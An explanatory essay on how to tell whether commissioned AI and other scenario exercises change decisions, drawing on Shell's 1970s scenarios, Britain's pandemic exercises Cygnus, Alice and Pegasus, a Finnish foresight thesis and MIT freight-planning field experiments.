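# Do commissioned AI scenario exercises change decisions or only raise awareness?

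## What a commissioned scenario exercise is and what it could change

A scenario exercise is an event or project in which people use stories of possible futures to examine their plans or choices. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the method from American planning for nuclear war after 1945 to large companies in the late 1960s. Governments, AI companies and research groups now run such exercises on advanced AI. Participants might consider what officials would do if a widely used system failed, or whether a policy would survive much faster progress. Organisers usually hope to improve decisions, but it is hard to tell whether they do, because an exercise can hold participants' attention for a whole day without changing any budget or rule.

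### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, meant as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes scenarios as a tool for exploring uncertainty and finding a course of action that can withstand a range of future conditions.

A forecaster names the most likely outcome or gives probabilities for several, and the forecast can later be judged against events. A scenario writer describes a small set of futures that cannot all come true, and readers ask what they would do in each. Pierre Wack, who had led the scenario team at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, explained in *Scenarios* (1985) why a company might want scenarios. He argued that forecasts are often accurate because the world changes little in most years, but that they fail at turning points, when managers need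 them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

The simplest way to build a set of scenarios is to cross two uncertainties. Wack did this in 1970 for Shell's French subsidiary. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the French state might keep its restrictive oil regime or liberalise it, which gave four futures. The Government Office for Science still teaches the technique in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), with a grid that crosses Britain's position in innovation (leader or follower) with the openness of nations. Wack found the results disappointing because the four futures led to obvious and contradictory advice. He came to think that a useful set must also separate what is still open from what past events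 have settled. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for instance, an observer knows the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

### Stress tests and tabletop exercises

Scenarios alone are not enough to decide what to do. *The Futures Toolkit*, a manual for civil servants from the Government Office for Science, puts scenarios under the heading "So what for our futures?" and stress-testing one step later, under "Now what do we do?"

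A stress test checks whether a policy still works in each of several scenarios. *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (Government Office for Science, 2024) provides a grid with policy options down the side and scenarios across the top. Participants mark each cell "robust", "modify" or "will not work". An option that fails in one scenario needs a redesign, or at least a warning sign for officials to watch. In *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024), the Environment Agency, which regulates the environment in England, describes a small stress test of its own. It had written a vision for environmental monitoring and statements of intent, such as real-time data from networked sensors. In a two-hour session, staff tested the statements against ready-made scenarios from a government report on wireless technology in 2030, to help decide which statements deserved priority.

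A two-hour stress test takes little time, but New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns in its notes on the method that participants are prone to confirmation bias. People who wrote a policy, or whose jobs depend on it, will tend to find that it passes.

A tabletop exercise is a scenario exercise in which participants play roles and talk through a crisis. A facilitator describes a development, the participants say what they would do, and the facilitator introduces the next one. Afterwards the organisers usually write an after-action report on what happened in the exercise and what should follow.

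Suppose a health ministry commissions a scenario exercise in a country where most hospitals use the same company's AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. In the scenario, the system starts to rank stroke patients too low one Friday night, after an update. Ministry officials, two hospital managers, the regulator and an engineer from the company take part. Within an hour, they discover that nobody has the power to order hospitals to go back to relying on nurses' judgement, and the two managers disagree about how long the change would take. A stress test looks for conditions in which an existing plan would fail, whereas this exercise starts with a crisis and leads the participants to discover that they have no plan.

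### Who asks for the exercise

The commissioner is the body that asks for an exercise, pays for it or co-hosts it, and could act on the result. British departments that lack the skills can hire one of 35 suppliers through a standing contract, according to the Government Office for Science. A commissioner can also share the work. In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a day-long workshop on AI and national security in Ottawa with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), according to the preface to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

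The people who run a self-initiated exercise also start it, and no client is obliged to use the result. Typically, a research group invites officials to play through an AI crisis. A public scenario also has no commissioner, and its writers publish it for anyone to read. AI 2027, from the AI Futures Project, is a well-known example, though it is unusual because its writers also meant it as a forecast.

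There are good reasons to expect a commissioned exercise to have more effect on decisions. The commissioner sets the question, so the answer should bear on a choice that somebody has to make, and it controls the budget, so it can pay for the change. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), two former Shell employees, offer some support for the first reason in *Living in the Futures*. They interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the company's scenario work and found that top managers in the 1980s largely ignored scenarios about global growth and shifts of power. One explanation people gave was that the planners had not listened to executives and had focused too much on the world at large and too little on energy and Shell. Kees van der Heijden, a new head of the team, responded with structured interviews about what worried the company's leaders, and his successor spent six months on more than 100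 such conversations, each three or four hours long. Wilkinson and Kupers conclude that scenarios with a narrow focus, such as a single project or country, led to better decisions, but that global ones did so "only indirectly". This is the judgement of two insiders who give no tally of decisions, but it fits the idea that a scenario does more when someone with a choice to make has set the question.

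A commissioner may still do nothing after the exercise, possibly because it was only for show. Wilkinson and Kupers recount that in retirement talks in 1981 and 1982, Wack borrowed the phrase "corporate rain dance" from the organisational theorist Russell Ackoff to describe the annual planning round, a ritual that doesn't affect what happens, although everyone later uses it to explain what did. Wack thought scenarios were a way out of this ritual, but they could just as easily become one, because an agency with a scenario report can tell parliament that it has thought about AI even if the report changed none of its decisions.

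A more ordinary problem is that the people with a free day for a workshop are often analysts, who cannot approve a budget or change a rule and must afterwards persuade superiors who did not attend. The client can also decide that the product is useless. Fosbrook describes a group at the Stanford Research Institute, under the engineer Willis Harman, that wrote long-range "alternative futures" for American education policy. The US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare cut the funding in 1972 because it wanted help with nearer problems and considered Harman's work unusable. A diluted version became the basis of a market-research method that sorts consumers by their values, so the work had a practical effect on people who had not commissioned it.

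### Five levels of effect

"Did the exercise have an effect?" is too coarse a question, since a minister who reads a report and a hospital that changes its night shift are both effects. It helps to distinguish five levels. In the invented health ministry they might look like this:

1. Attention. The minister's office reads the after-action report, and the patient-ranking system appears on the agenda of two meetings.
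2. Belief. The head of emergency care used to think that hospitals could go back to nurses' judgement within an hour. She now thinks it would take a day.
3. Planning document. Officials add a page to the national emergency plan. It names the person who may order the switch and obliges every hospital to keep a paper procedure.
4. Decision. The ministry sets aside money for yearly drills and makes advance notice of updates a condition of the company's next contract.
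5. Action carried out. Hospitals hold the drills, and the company starts to send the notices.

If an exercise changes only what people pay attention to and believe, it has had only an awareness effect. A decision effect is a choice, budget, rule or plan that would have been different without the exercise. The requirement that it would have been different is the hardest to meet. Suppose the ministry had already budgeted for the drills in the spring, before anyone played the game. An observer could find both the money and the drills, even though the exercise had changed neither. Showing that the exercise caused a change is called attribution, and it usually takes some comparison with what would have happened without the exercise.

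The levels need not come in order. A minister may pay for drills because a newspaper covered the exercise, even if the ministry's experts have not changed their minds. The planning document is the hardest level to judge, because text is easy to add. A new page in an emergency plan counts as a decision effect if the exercise led to it, but the effect is weak until somebody funds the measures on that page. An effect that reaches the fifth level is not necessarily a good one.

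### Shell, Wack and the oil shock

Much of the argument about whether scenarios change decisions goes back to Shell in the early 1970s. These were commissioned exercises, which Shell's own planners wrote for its managers. In Wack's account, the company had used a planning system since 1965 that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies then suggested that oil would turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market. In 1971 the planners presented four scenarios to top management. The numbers were sensible, but no strategic thinking or action followed. The historian Thomas Turnbull worked from Wack's papers in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022) and likewise found that the June 1971 presentation did little to persuade Wack's colleagues.

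In September 1972 the planners tried again, with six scenarios in two families. In one family, an oil supply disruption arrived around 1975, when the price agreement between companies and producing countries was due for renegotiation. In the other, the disruption did not happen, and the scenarios were meant to show managers how much would have to go right to avoid it. Wack called one of these the "three miracles" scenario. First, companies would have to find very large reserves in every oil region at once. Second, producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, even where they could not usefully spend the money. Third, no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity left. Top managers took notice and agreed to extend scenario planning and to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries informally. In the following months, though,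 Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios, but he does not explain how he counted.

Wack concluded from the failure that managers decide on the basis of a mental picture of how the world works, and that scenarios are "like water on a stone" unless they change that picture. In terms of the five levels, he was claiming that a report can win plenty of attention but won't change decisions unless it also changes beliefs. The team therefore designed the 1973 scenarios to change how managers saw the world. They compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water round the bend. They told the managers in charge of exploration that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and marketers that theirs would become a low-growth industry. Wack judged this set a success, and added that the events of October 1973,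 when the oil embargo began, soon convinced any remaining doubters. The embargo weakens the case for the scenarios' influence, since it would have changed minds even at an oil company that had none.

In a less careful popular account, the journalist Art Kleiner wrote in the management magazine strategy+business that scenario planning had alerted Shell's directors in advance to the 1973 oil crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union. Wilkinson and Kupers accept that the managing directors had considered a scenario comparable to the 1973 crisis before it hit. But they know of no solid example of Shell anticipating events better than its competitors, and they call the story about the 1970s oil crises a "mythology".

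The details are also doubtful. Michael Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, notes that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, had privately guessed $10 to $12. By his account, the image of the rapids entered the scenario books only in October 1974, a year after the embargo, whereas Wack presents it as central to the 1973 set. Jefferson had reason to favour his own forecast and describes the article as personal memories, so his dating deserves some caution. The price is stronger evidence because it comes from the scenario book itself.

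Fosbrook goes further and argues that business journalists, editors and ghostwriters largely made Wack's reputation from the late 1980s on, and that a direct link between the scenarios and Shell's strategy or profits is questionable. Shell insiders also assembled and paid for the only public collection of the scenario records, which makes the story difficult to check. Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2020) describes a "mythologization" and argues that the scenarios were also meant to persuade governments, the public and Shell's own managers that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. If she is right, Shell partly wanted to change other people's beliefs, and a search through Shell's own decisions would miss any such change.

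The scenarios may still have had an effect. Turnbull replies to Fosbrook that Wack's papers contain evidence that they influenced the company. Shell's leaders decided to warn consumer governments, and in October 1973 Wack and other planners travelled to deliver the warnings. The planners' ideas also reached Edward Heath's government in Britain, partly through oil-company staff on loan to it. But other oil companies were giving governments similar warnings, so Shell might have done the same without a scenario team.

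The clearest candidate for a decision that scenarios changed is one Shell came to regret. One of the 1971 scenarios gave coal and nuclear power a much larger share of the world's energy. According to Jefferson, this line of thought led Shell to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a gas-cooled reactor design, in 1973. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought Shell out in 1981. Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, recalled that the scenario team's work had led directly to the investments in coal and nuclear. If so, the scenarios reached the fifth level, at considerable cost. But Fosbrook dates Shell's hasty entry into nuclear power and coal to the mid-1960s, so the scenario may mainly have given managers a reason for something they already wanted to do.

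## How the effect of an exercise on decisions is measured

Historians still disagree about Shell because most of the evidence is memoirs and papers collected by insiders. Government exercises should be easier to study, because researchers can question officials who are still in post and compare plans from before and after the exercise, but few do. The School of International Futures, in *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), looked at how eight countries use foresight, the usual government word for scenario exercises and related methods such as tracking trends. It found limited evidence of impact, and most of the available case studies described a single project or unit. Its interviews suggested that policy-makers valued the work, but that it was much harder to show that a piece of foresight had directly caused a particular change in policy.

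The Government Office for Science paid for that study, and the School has carried out foresight work with more than 50 organisations. Both had reason to hope for proof of impact, so their failure to find much is fairly believable. Evaluation has improved only slowly since. The OECD's *Building Anticipatory Capacity with Strategic Foresight in Government*, which assesses Lithuania, Italy and Malta as they stood in September 2024, still calls the evaluation of foresight underdeveloped. In *How well do we think about the future?*, the evaluators' network BetterEvaluation gives some reasons: few people who run foresight exercises know how to evaluate them, many see little value in doing so, and until recently they had no clear guidelines or measures.

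### Head counts, exit surveys and tests

Use is the easiest thing to measure, by counting how many people came, how many departments asked for the scenarios, and how often officials mentioned them. For example, the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks officials' assessments of proposed laws, judged in its 2022 report that eighteen of the assessments it had examined took adequate account of foresight. Such a count measures only attention, the first of the five levels. All eighteen assessments may contain a paragraph on the year 2040 and still recommend what their writers already intended to recommend.

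Organisers' own descriptions of their work are more detailed than counts, but they often don't show whether decisions changed either. For example, the OECD describes a British project on obesity in which the Government Office for Science tested 17 policy responses against four scenarios and found that some existing policies were not robust. An evaluator would still have to find out whether any minister dropped or redesigned one of those policies.

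Organisers sometimes claim much more. In the autumn of 2025 Britain held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in its history, in which every government department responded to a simulated pathogen over several weeks. The UK government's press release *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes the strategy as "directly informed" by early findings from the exercise. This claim is about a planning document, the third level, though a quick reader might also connect Pegasus with the £1 billion. The government ran the exercise, wrote the strategy and issued the press release, so it had no reason to say if the strategy would have been much the same without Pegasus. Evaluators can use such statements to decide where to look for an effect.

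Exit surveys at least collect the views of people other than the organiser. Suppose 18 of 20 participants tick "very useful" on a form after the exercise on the faulty patient-ranking system run by the invented health ministry from the previous section. People tend to be polite after spending a day as guests, and the answer doesn't commit them to anything. Answers about whether the exercise changed their minds are even harder to interpret, because participants have to remember what they thought that morning. Someone who has just learned that hospitals would need a day to go back to nurses' judgement may sincerely feel that she always knew it. An exit survey can therefore provide evidence about participants' attention and, less reliably, their beliefs.

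A before-and-after test does not rely on participants' memories of what they used to believe. The organisers ask every participant a week beforehand how long the switch would take, and ask again afterwards. If the typical answer moves from one hour to one day, the group's belief has changed, and nobody had to judge their own open-mindedness. The test can still mislead if a newspaper reported a real failure at a hospital that week, or if participants picked up which answer the facilitator wanted. Beliefs can also fade, so a third round of questions six months later is more informative than the second. Even a lasting change of belief does not show whether the ministry paid for the drills.

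### Asking the people who decide

Interviews can go further, because a manager can describe how a particular decision was made. Wilkinson and Kupers relied on interviews to study Shell. A good interviewer starts from one decision and works backwards, asking what the draft looked like before the exercise, who objected to it and what changed their mind. The answers can provide evidence at the fourth level, but only as testimony.

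A Finnish study shows how hard it can be to measure an exercise's effect on decisions. Kela, the agency that pays Finland's pensions, housing allowances and other social benefits, has done systematic foresight since 2020. It wrote scenarios for 2030 and later set up five groups, of more than 50 employees in total, to look for signs of change. The groups describe what they find on cards, which staff condense into a "future radar" and a list of strategic assumptions for the eleven-member management team. In the master's thesis *How does foresight create impact?*, Oinonen (2025) tried to find out what this work had done for Kela, including its effect on strategic decisions.

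Oinonen reviewed more than twenty published frameworks for assessing foresight and found that most remained theoretical. Oinonen used several of them, along with Kela's own aims, to derive ten kinds of possible impact, such as learning, cooperation and influence on legislation. Oinonen then interviewed 13 employees by video in October 2024, for 30 to 60 minutes each, and sent the management team a short questionnaire. Managers had been too busy for interviews, so the interviewees were the people who produced the foresight, not those who were supposed to use it.

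Ten of the 13 interviewees named concrete achievements, mostly the cards, the radar and other products of the process itself. Some thought the number of cards would be a reasonable measure of success. Nine said the management team was committed, citing mainly that it had allowed the process to exist and let staff take part. Only five mentioned benefits for strategy. One team had been inspired to write a customer questionnaire, and foresight had contributed to Kela's proposal for a simpler model of social insurance. An evaluator could follow up either of these more specific examples.

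Four of the eleven managers returned the questionnaire. They strongly agreed that foresight helped them understand the agency's surroundings, and most agreed that it had concretely supported their decisions. They disagreed about whether the information reached them in a suitable form and whether their own working habits let them use it well. Oinonen concluded that it was hard to say whether the process had directly affected strategic decisions.

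Oinonen acknowledges that Kela chose the interviewees, who included members of its own foresight team, and decided which materials to share. Kela also saw the managers' questionnaire in advance and had the right to review the thesis before publication. These conditions would tend to make foresight look better, which gives some weight to the study's cautious conclusion. But four questionnaires would probably not have revealed even a large effect on decisions. The study is good evidence that foresight at Kela changed what participants noticed and how they thought, but weak evidence for or against an effect on the managers' decisions.

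### Following a finding into later documents

Evaluators who cannot interview a minister can search the ministry's later strategies, budgets and rules for findings from the after-action report. Anyone can do this with a public text such as the British government's AI 2030 scenarios. The method works best with unusual findings, because a general promise to "strengthen resilience" could have come from many other sources. For example, if an exercise reveals that no one has been named to order hospitals to stop using a patient-ranking system, and the health ministry's new emergency plan names that person, the exercise is a likely source.

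Pegasus left this kind of trace. In a House of Lords exchange from January 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister said that interim findings had gone into the draft pandemic strategy. Evaluation of the first three phases was still under way, and a final phase on recovery was planned for the summer. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* lists early findings from Pegasus among its sources, alongside lessons from Covid-19 and the public inquiry into it. But the government had already promised a new strategy in its reply to the inquiry, and the previous plan, from 2011, was long out of date, so a new strategy was coming with or without the exercise. To find out what Pegasus added, someone would have to compare the text with a draft from before autumn 2025.

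This example uses invented numbers to show how strongly a citation suggests that an exercise caused a decision. A year after the exercise on the patient-ranking system, the health ministry makes advance notice of updates a condition of the company's contract. Before reading the decision paper, an evaluator puts the probability that the exercise caused this decision at 0.30, meaning that the ministry would otherwise have decided differently. If the exercise did cause the decision, the evaluator expects officials to cite it in the paper with probability 0.40. They might leave it out because such papers are short, or because a minister prefers to present the idea as her own. If the exercise did not cause the decision, officials might still cite it for show, with probability 0.05.

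Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the probability of cause if the paper cites the exercise:

(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 ÷ 0.155 ≈ 0.77

If the paper is silent, the chances of silence take the place of the chances of a citation:

(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.18 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 0.21

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such decisions, the exercise caused 300, and officials cite it in 120 of those. It had no effect on the other 700, but officials cite it in 35 of them. The exercise therefore influenced the decision in 120 of the 155 papers that cite it, or about 77 per cent. It also influenced the decision in 180 of the 845 papers that do not cite it, or about 21 per cent.

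So a citation raises the evaluator's probability from 0.30 to 0.77, while silence lowers it only to 0.21. Silence is weak evidence because officials would usually say nothing even if the exercise had been decisive. Finding no mention of an exercise in a government's published decisions therefore does little to show that it had no effect.

A citation is weaker evidence when officials cite exercises more freely. If an exercise was large and expensive and ministers want to show that the money was well spent, the chance of a decorative citation might be 0.20 instead of 0.05. The same citation would then raise the probability only to about 0.46. Pegasus, with thousands of participants and a public promise to report the findings, is probably closer to this second case.

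### Whether anyone carried out the recommendations

Officials can copy a recommendation into a strategy and then forget about it. An implementation audit checks whether anyone carried out each recommendation. Britain has an unusually well-documented example, because officials rehearsed for a pandemic before a real one occurred, and a public inquiry later had access to the files.

More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. They came from the health service, 13 government departments, local emergency partnerships and six prisons. They worked through four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre, set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that was affecting up to half the population and causing 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope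 with a severe pandemic.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes what happened after the exercise. In February 2017 a ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards agreed that the government should consider encouraging people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, plan for several kinds of pandemic, and look at more radical ways to slow transmission. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. The next month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but the board's work plan left out all three points. By August the head of the civil contingencies secretariat was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources. The work was due to finish in early 2018, but ministers postponed the deadline by a year. The subcommittee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials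 prepared for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal, and it next met on 23 January 2020.

In June 2020, just after the first wave of Covid-19, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The progress table behind this figure, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published among its evidence, lists eight lessons as fully addressed and six of the remaining 14 as partly addressed through new plans and policies. In terms of the five levels, those six had only reached a planning document. Scotland kept its own tally and had eight incomplete when the virus arrived.

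The completed work included a draft law for an influenza pandemic. The health charity Future Care Capital, summarising an official review of the government's preparations, says the draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. This is the clearest recorded effect on a decision. Parliament would surely have passed some emergency law in 2020 without Cygnus, so the exercise probably affected how quickly the Act was ready and what it contained.

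The National Audit Office found that the government had paused or postponed several areas of pandemic planning to free up staff for leaving the European Union, including a flu exercise meant for 2019–20, as The Herald reported. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepts that this took people away but thinks that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found it reassuring to hear about Cygnus and the board, because there was a structure to deal with the problems. If that is right, an exercise that found the country unprepared helped to convince the responsible minister that the problems were being dealt with.

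Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise, did worse. In February 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by another coronavirus. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled its own outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department, which had commissioned the exercise, was responsible for assigning each action but never did. Some were partly done anyway, but not these two. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that an earlier and fuller understanding of the Asian response might have helped it start building testing systems sooner. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that reports on exercises had become "an end in themselves".

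An implementation audit can reach the fourth and fifth levels, which makes it the most useful of the methods that don't need a comparison group. It has three weaknesses. Officials have to decide what counts as finished, and according to the Cygnus table, the lessons and the board's work programme "do not match one-for-one". An audit is also weak evidence of cause. Many of the lessons of Cygnus had already come up in exercises during the previous decade, so a department that acted on one of them may have been responding to something older. Finally, an auditor doesn't assess whether the recommendations were the right ones. Cygnus began in the seventh week of an outbreak and the players couldn't practise stopping the virus early, so the government could have completed all 22 lessons and still lacked a system for mass testing.

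Publishing the audit would make an exercise's effect easier to measure. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan setting out who will do what. In the health ministry example, suppose such a duty made officials account for every recommendation, so that a decision caused by the exercise would cite it with probability 0.95. If a decision didn't cite the exercise, the probability that the exercise caused it would then fall from 0.30 to about 0.02.

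The Scottish Government already publishes a tracker of this kind for the inquiry's own recommendations. It lists the promised action for each one and the progress up to January 2026. For the recommendation to hold a pandemic exercise at least every three years, the promised action was to take part in Exercise Pegasus. An official can truthfully report progress on that recommendation once the exercise has taken place, even if the exercise changes nothing.

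### Comparison groups

With all these methods, the evaluator has to guess the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the exercise. A comparison group provides an estimate instead. Suppose the health ministry has 80 hospitals, can afford to invite 40 to its exercise, and chooses the 40 by lot. A year later an inspector visits all 80 and finds that 25 of the invited hospitals and 10 of the others have held a drill. Because the invitations were random, the best estimate is that the exercise led about 15 hospitals to hold a drill they would not otherwise have held. This method reaches the fifth level and also deals with attribution.

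Researchers have mostly used comparison groups to study beliefs rather than decisions, as in the field experiments with transport planners described in the next section. Beliefs are easier to compare because many people can answer the same question about a policy. A national government decides only once whether to rewrite its pandemic plan, and researchers can't observe what it would have decided if officials had skipped the exercise.

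Evaluators can sometimes make a rough comparison between organisations that took part in an exercise and those that didn't. According to a local government witness at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, eight of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in their area, took part in Exercise Cygnus. An evaluator could have compared the later plans of those eight with those of the other 34, though the eight may have been keener or better prepared to begin with.

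Comparing whole countries is even riskier. The School of International Futures mentions that Singapore, whose government has one of the oldest foresight systems, recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other nations. But Singapore differs from other nations in many ways unrelated to scenarios, and these could explain its recovery. The School also points to studies that link the maturity of companies' foresight to their financial performance, but profitable companies can more easily afford a foresight team.

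The inquiry's evidence also compares a real outbreak with a rehearsed one. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea built up spare hospital beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It detected Covid-19 cases in January 2020 and soon had a response in place. Britain rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016 and discussed South Korea's experience during the exercise, but it had no system for large-scale testing when Covid-19 arrived. A comparison of two countries proves little, though it fits the suspicion that living through a crisis changes budgets in a way that rehearsing one rarely does.

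### Many causes, long delays and settled decisions

Even when a decision closely follows an exercise, it usually has other possible causes. In March 2015 English hospitals and health agencies rehearsed an Ebola outbreak, and the organisers found serious problems with treating several patients at once. Shortly afterwards the health service set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which commissioned four new treatment centres with two beds each. But a real Ebola epidemic was under way in West Africa at the time, and the health service's witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the main reason for the programme was the continuing threat from airborne diseases such as MERS and avian influenza. The exercise may have been decisive, sped up the decision or made no difference.

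For cases like this, BetterEvaluation recommends contribution analysis. The evaluator writes down each step by which the exercise was supposed to lead to the decision, looks for evidence of each one, and does the same for rival explanations. For the Ebola exercise, the evaluator would check whether the people who designed the programme had read the report, and whether a proposal for more beds was already circulating in February. The method can't put a number on the effect, but it can rule out the exercise as the cause, as it would if the February proposal already included the same eight beds.

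Secrecy makes these checks difficult and may also stop an exercise from affecting decisions. The association representing English local councils obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and it first heard of Exercise Alice in autumn 2022. Its chief executive testified that knowing about issues such as the importance of quarantine would have changed local planning. National security exercises are often more closely guarded than these, so finding no public trace of an effect is weak evidence that there was none.

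The School of International Futures points out that effects can also take years to appear, and by then the people who took part have often moved on. Elections add to the difficulty. Participants in OECD focus groups in Lithuania said that changes of leadership could disrupt the country's long-term strategy for 2050, and earlier research there found that new governments are reluctant to carry out visions they inherit. An evaluator who returns after one year may therefore be too early to see a decision, but by the fifth year a new minister may have dropped the plan.

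Officials in the European Union and elsewhere tend to run foresight as a one-off exercise at the start of the policy cycle, when they are choosing issues or drafting a first version, and seldom return to it when they evaluate the policy. The European Commission has told its staff to use foresight in evaluations too, but its guidance covers that stage in much less detail than the assessment of new proposals. As a result, officials often miss the chance to ask whether the scenarios made any difference.

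Finally, the decision may have been made before the exercise. A department that has already chosen a policy can hold an exercise to win over doubters or to show that it has consulted widely. In the research that Oinonen reviews, one recognised function of foresight is symbolic: to signal that a government makes policy rationally. Such an exercise will score well on almost every measure, because the participants enjoy the day, the final policy cites the report, and officials promptly carry out recommendations that they had already funded. The best protection is for the commissioner to write down what it intends to decide before the exercise and give the sealed note to someone outside the team, who opens it a year later and compares it with the actual decision.

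## Field experiments on how scenarios change expert judgement

In the spring and early summer of 2011, three American transport bodies held scenario workshops. Before each workshop, researchers asked the invited experts what they thought the host should build, and they asked the same questions twice more afterwards. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) analyses the answers. These recorded the experts' opinions and not the hosts' intentions, so they can show changes in belief but not in decisions. The researchers' literature search had found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students.

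### The freight workshops

The workshops were part of Future Freight Flows, a publicly funded project in which MIT researchers wrote four scenarios for American goods transport in 2037 and tried them out with six host organisations. Barbara Ivanov, who directed freight planning at the Washington State Department of Transportation, summarised the scenarios in *Scenario Planning Applications for Freight Transportation* (2014), a set of Federal Highway Administration webinar slides. The scenarios were a world of free trade much like the present, a North American trading bloc, a heavily regulated green world, and a world in which technology has made goods plentiful.

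Study I took place at Ivanov's department, and Study III at the US Department of Transportation. Study II took place at an ocean port, which must be Long Beach in California because it is the only port among the six hosts in the National Academies' *Scenario Planning Workshop Design*.

Each host chose a list of possible investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports, and invited people who knew the region's freight. They were typically owners of transport firms, executives at large companies and government planners. A few days before the workshop, these experts filled in an online questionnaire. In Studies I and II, they answered whether the host should make each investment, looking 30 years ahead, and how sure they were.

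Each expert then received a brochure describing one scenario. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so that every group had a similar mix of shippers, carriers and planners. In the morning, each group of 10 to 15 people watched a fictional newscast from its scenario and discussed what that world would mean for the region. Using poker chips on a large sheet, each member divided 100 points among the investments that would be most useful in that world and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. Everyone then filled in the questionnaire again. In the afternoon, the groups saw all the scenarios, compared their votes and discussed which investments looked useful in every scenario, before answering the questionnaire a third time.

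Every expert worked with a scenario. The hosts wanted advice from everyone they had invited, so the researchers could not have a control group. Random assignment lets them compare experts who had different scenarios, but not experts with and without one.

### Many changes and a steady average

In Study I, experts judged 16 investments before the workshop and again after seeing all the scenarios, which gave 343 pairs of judgements by the same person on the same investment. In 189 pairs (55.1 per cent), the expert changed the recommendation, the degree of confidence, or both. Votes in favour of building fell from 274 to 249, or from 80 to 73 per cent. Overall confidence did not change significantly (p = 0.13).

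In Study II, the experts judged 15 investments on a finer, seven-step confidence scale. They changed 198 of 285 judgements (69.5 per cent), but their mean confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814.

In *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) found that changes in experts' judgements largely cancelled out in Washington State. The experts expressed the highest level of confidence in 158 judgements before the workshop and 157 afterwards, as 51 judgements dropped from the top level and 50 rose to it. For example, five experts who had been highly certain that the state should invest in cargo airports in its western half became less certain or changed to "no". Six others, who had opposed investment in the Columbia and Snake river waterways or supported it with little confidence, backed it with the highest confidence after the workshop.

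Expert support for the airports weakened and support for the waterways grew, but an evaluator who looked only at average confidence would have missed both changes. A planner has to choose between projects, and if a host ranks them partly by expert support, these changes can alter its ranking.

The changes could also be random. People who answer the same questionnaire twice often choose a different answer the second time for no particular reason, and this variation would also leave the average unchanged. It would produce a higher rate of change in Study II, because a seven-step scale gives people more chances to land on a different step than a four-step scale. The experts and investments also differed between the studies, so this comparison is weak evidence. The researchers could have measured the random variation without excluding anyone by asking a randomly chosen half of the experts to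 fill in the first questionnaire twice before sending out any brochures.

Many answers are also missing. The National Academies list 61 people who agreed to take part in Washington State. If they had all judged all 16 investments both times, there would have been 976 pairs of judgements instead of 343. The researchers left out "do not know" answers, and some experts probably skipped the last questionnaire, which they could complete up to a week after the workshop. Study II did not offer "do not know", but usable pairs still fell from 404 after the morning session to 285 at the end. The people who kept answering may have been those most impressed by the day.

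The steady average also conflicts with two of the student experiments, which produced opposite results. According to Phadnis and colleagues, Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as profit margin and market share after using scenarios, which means they had become less confident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

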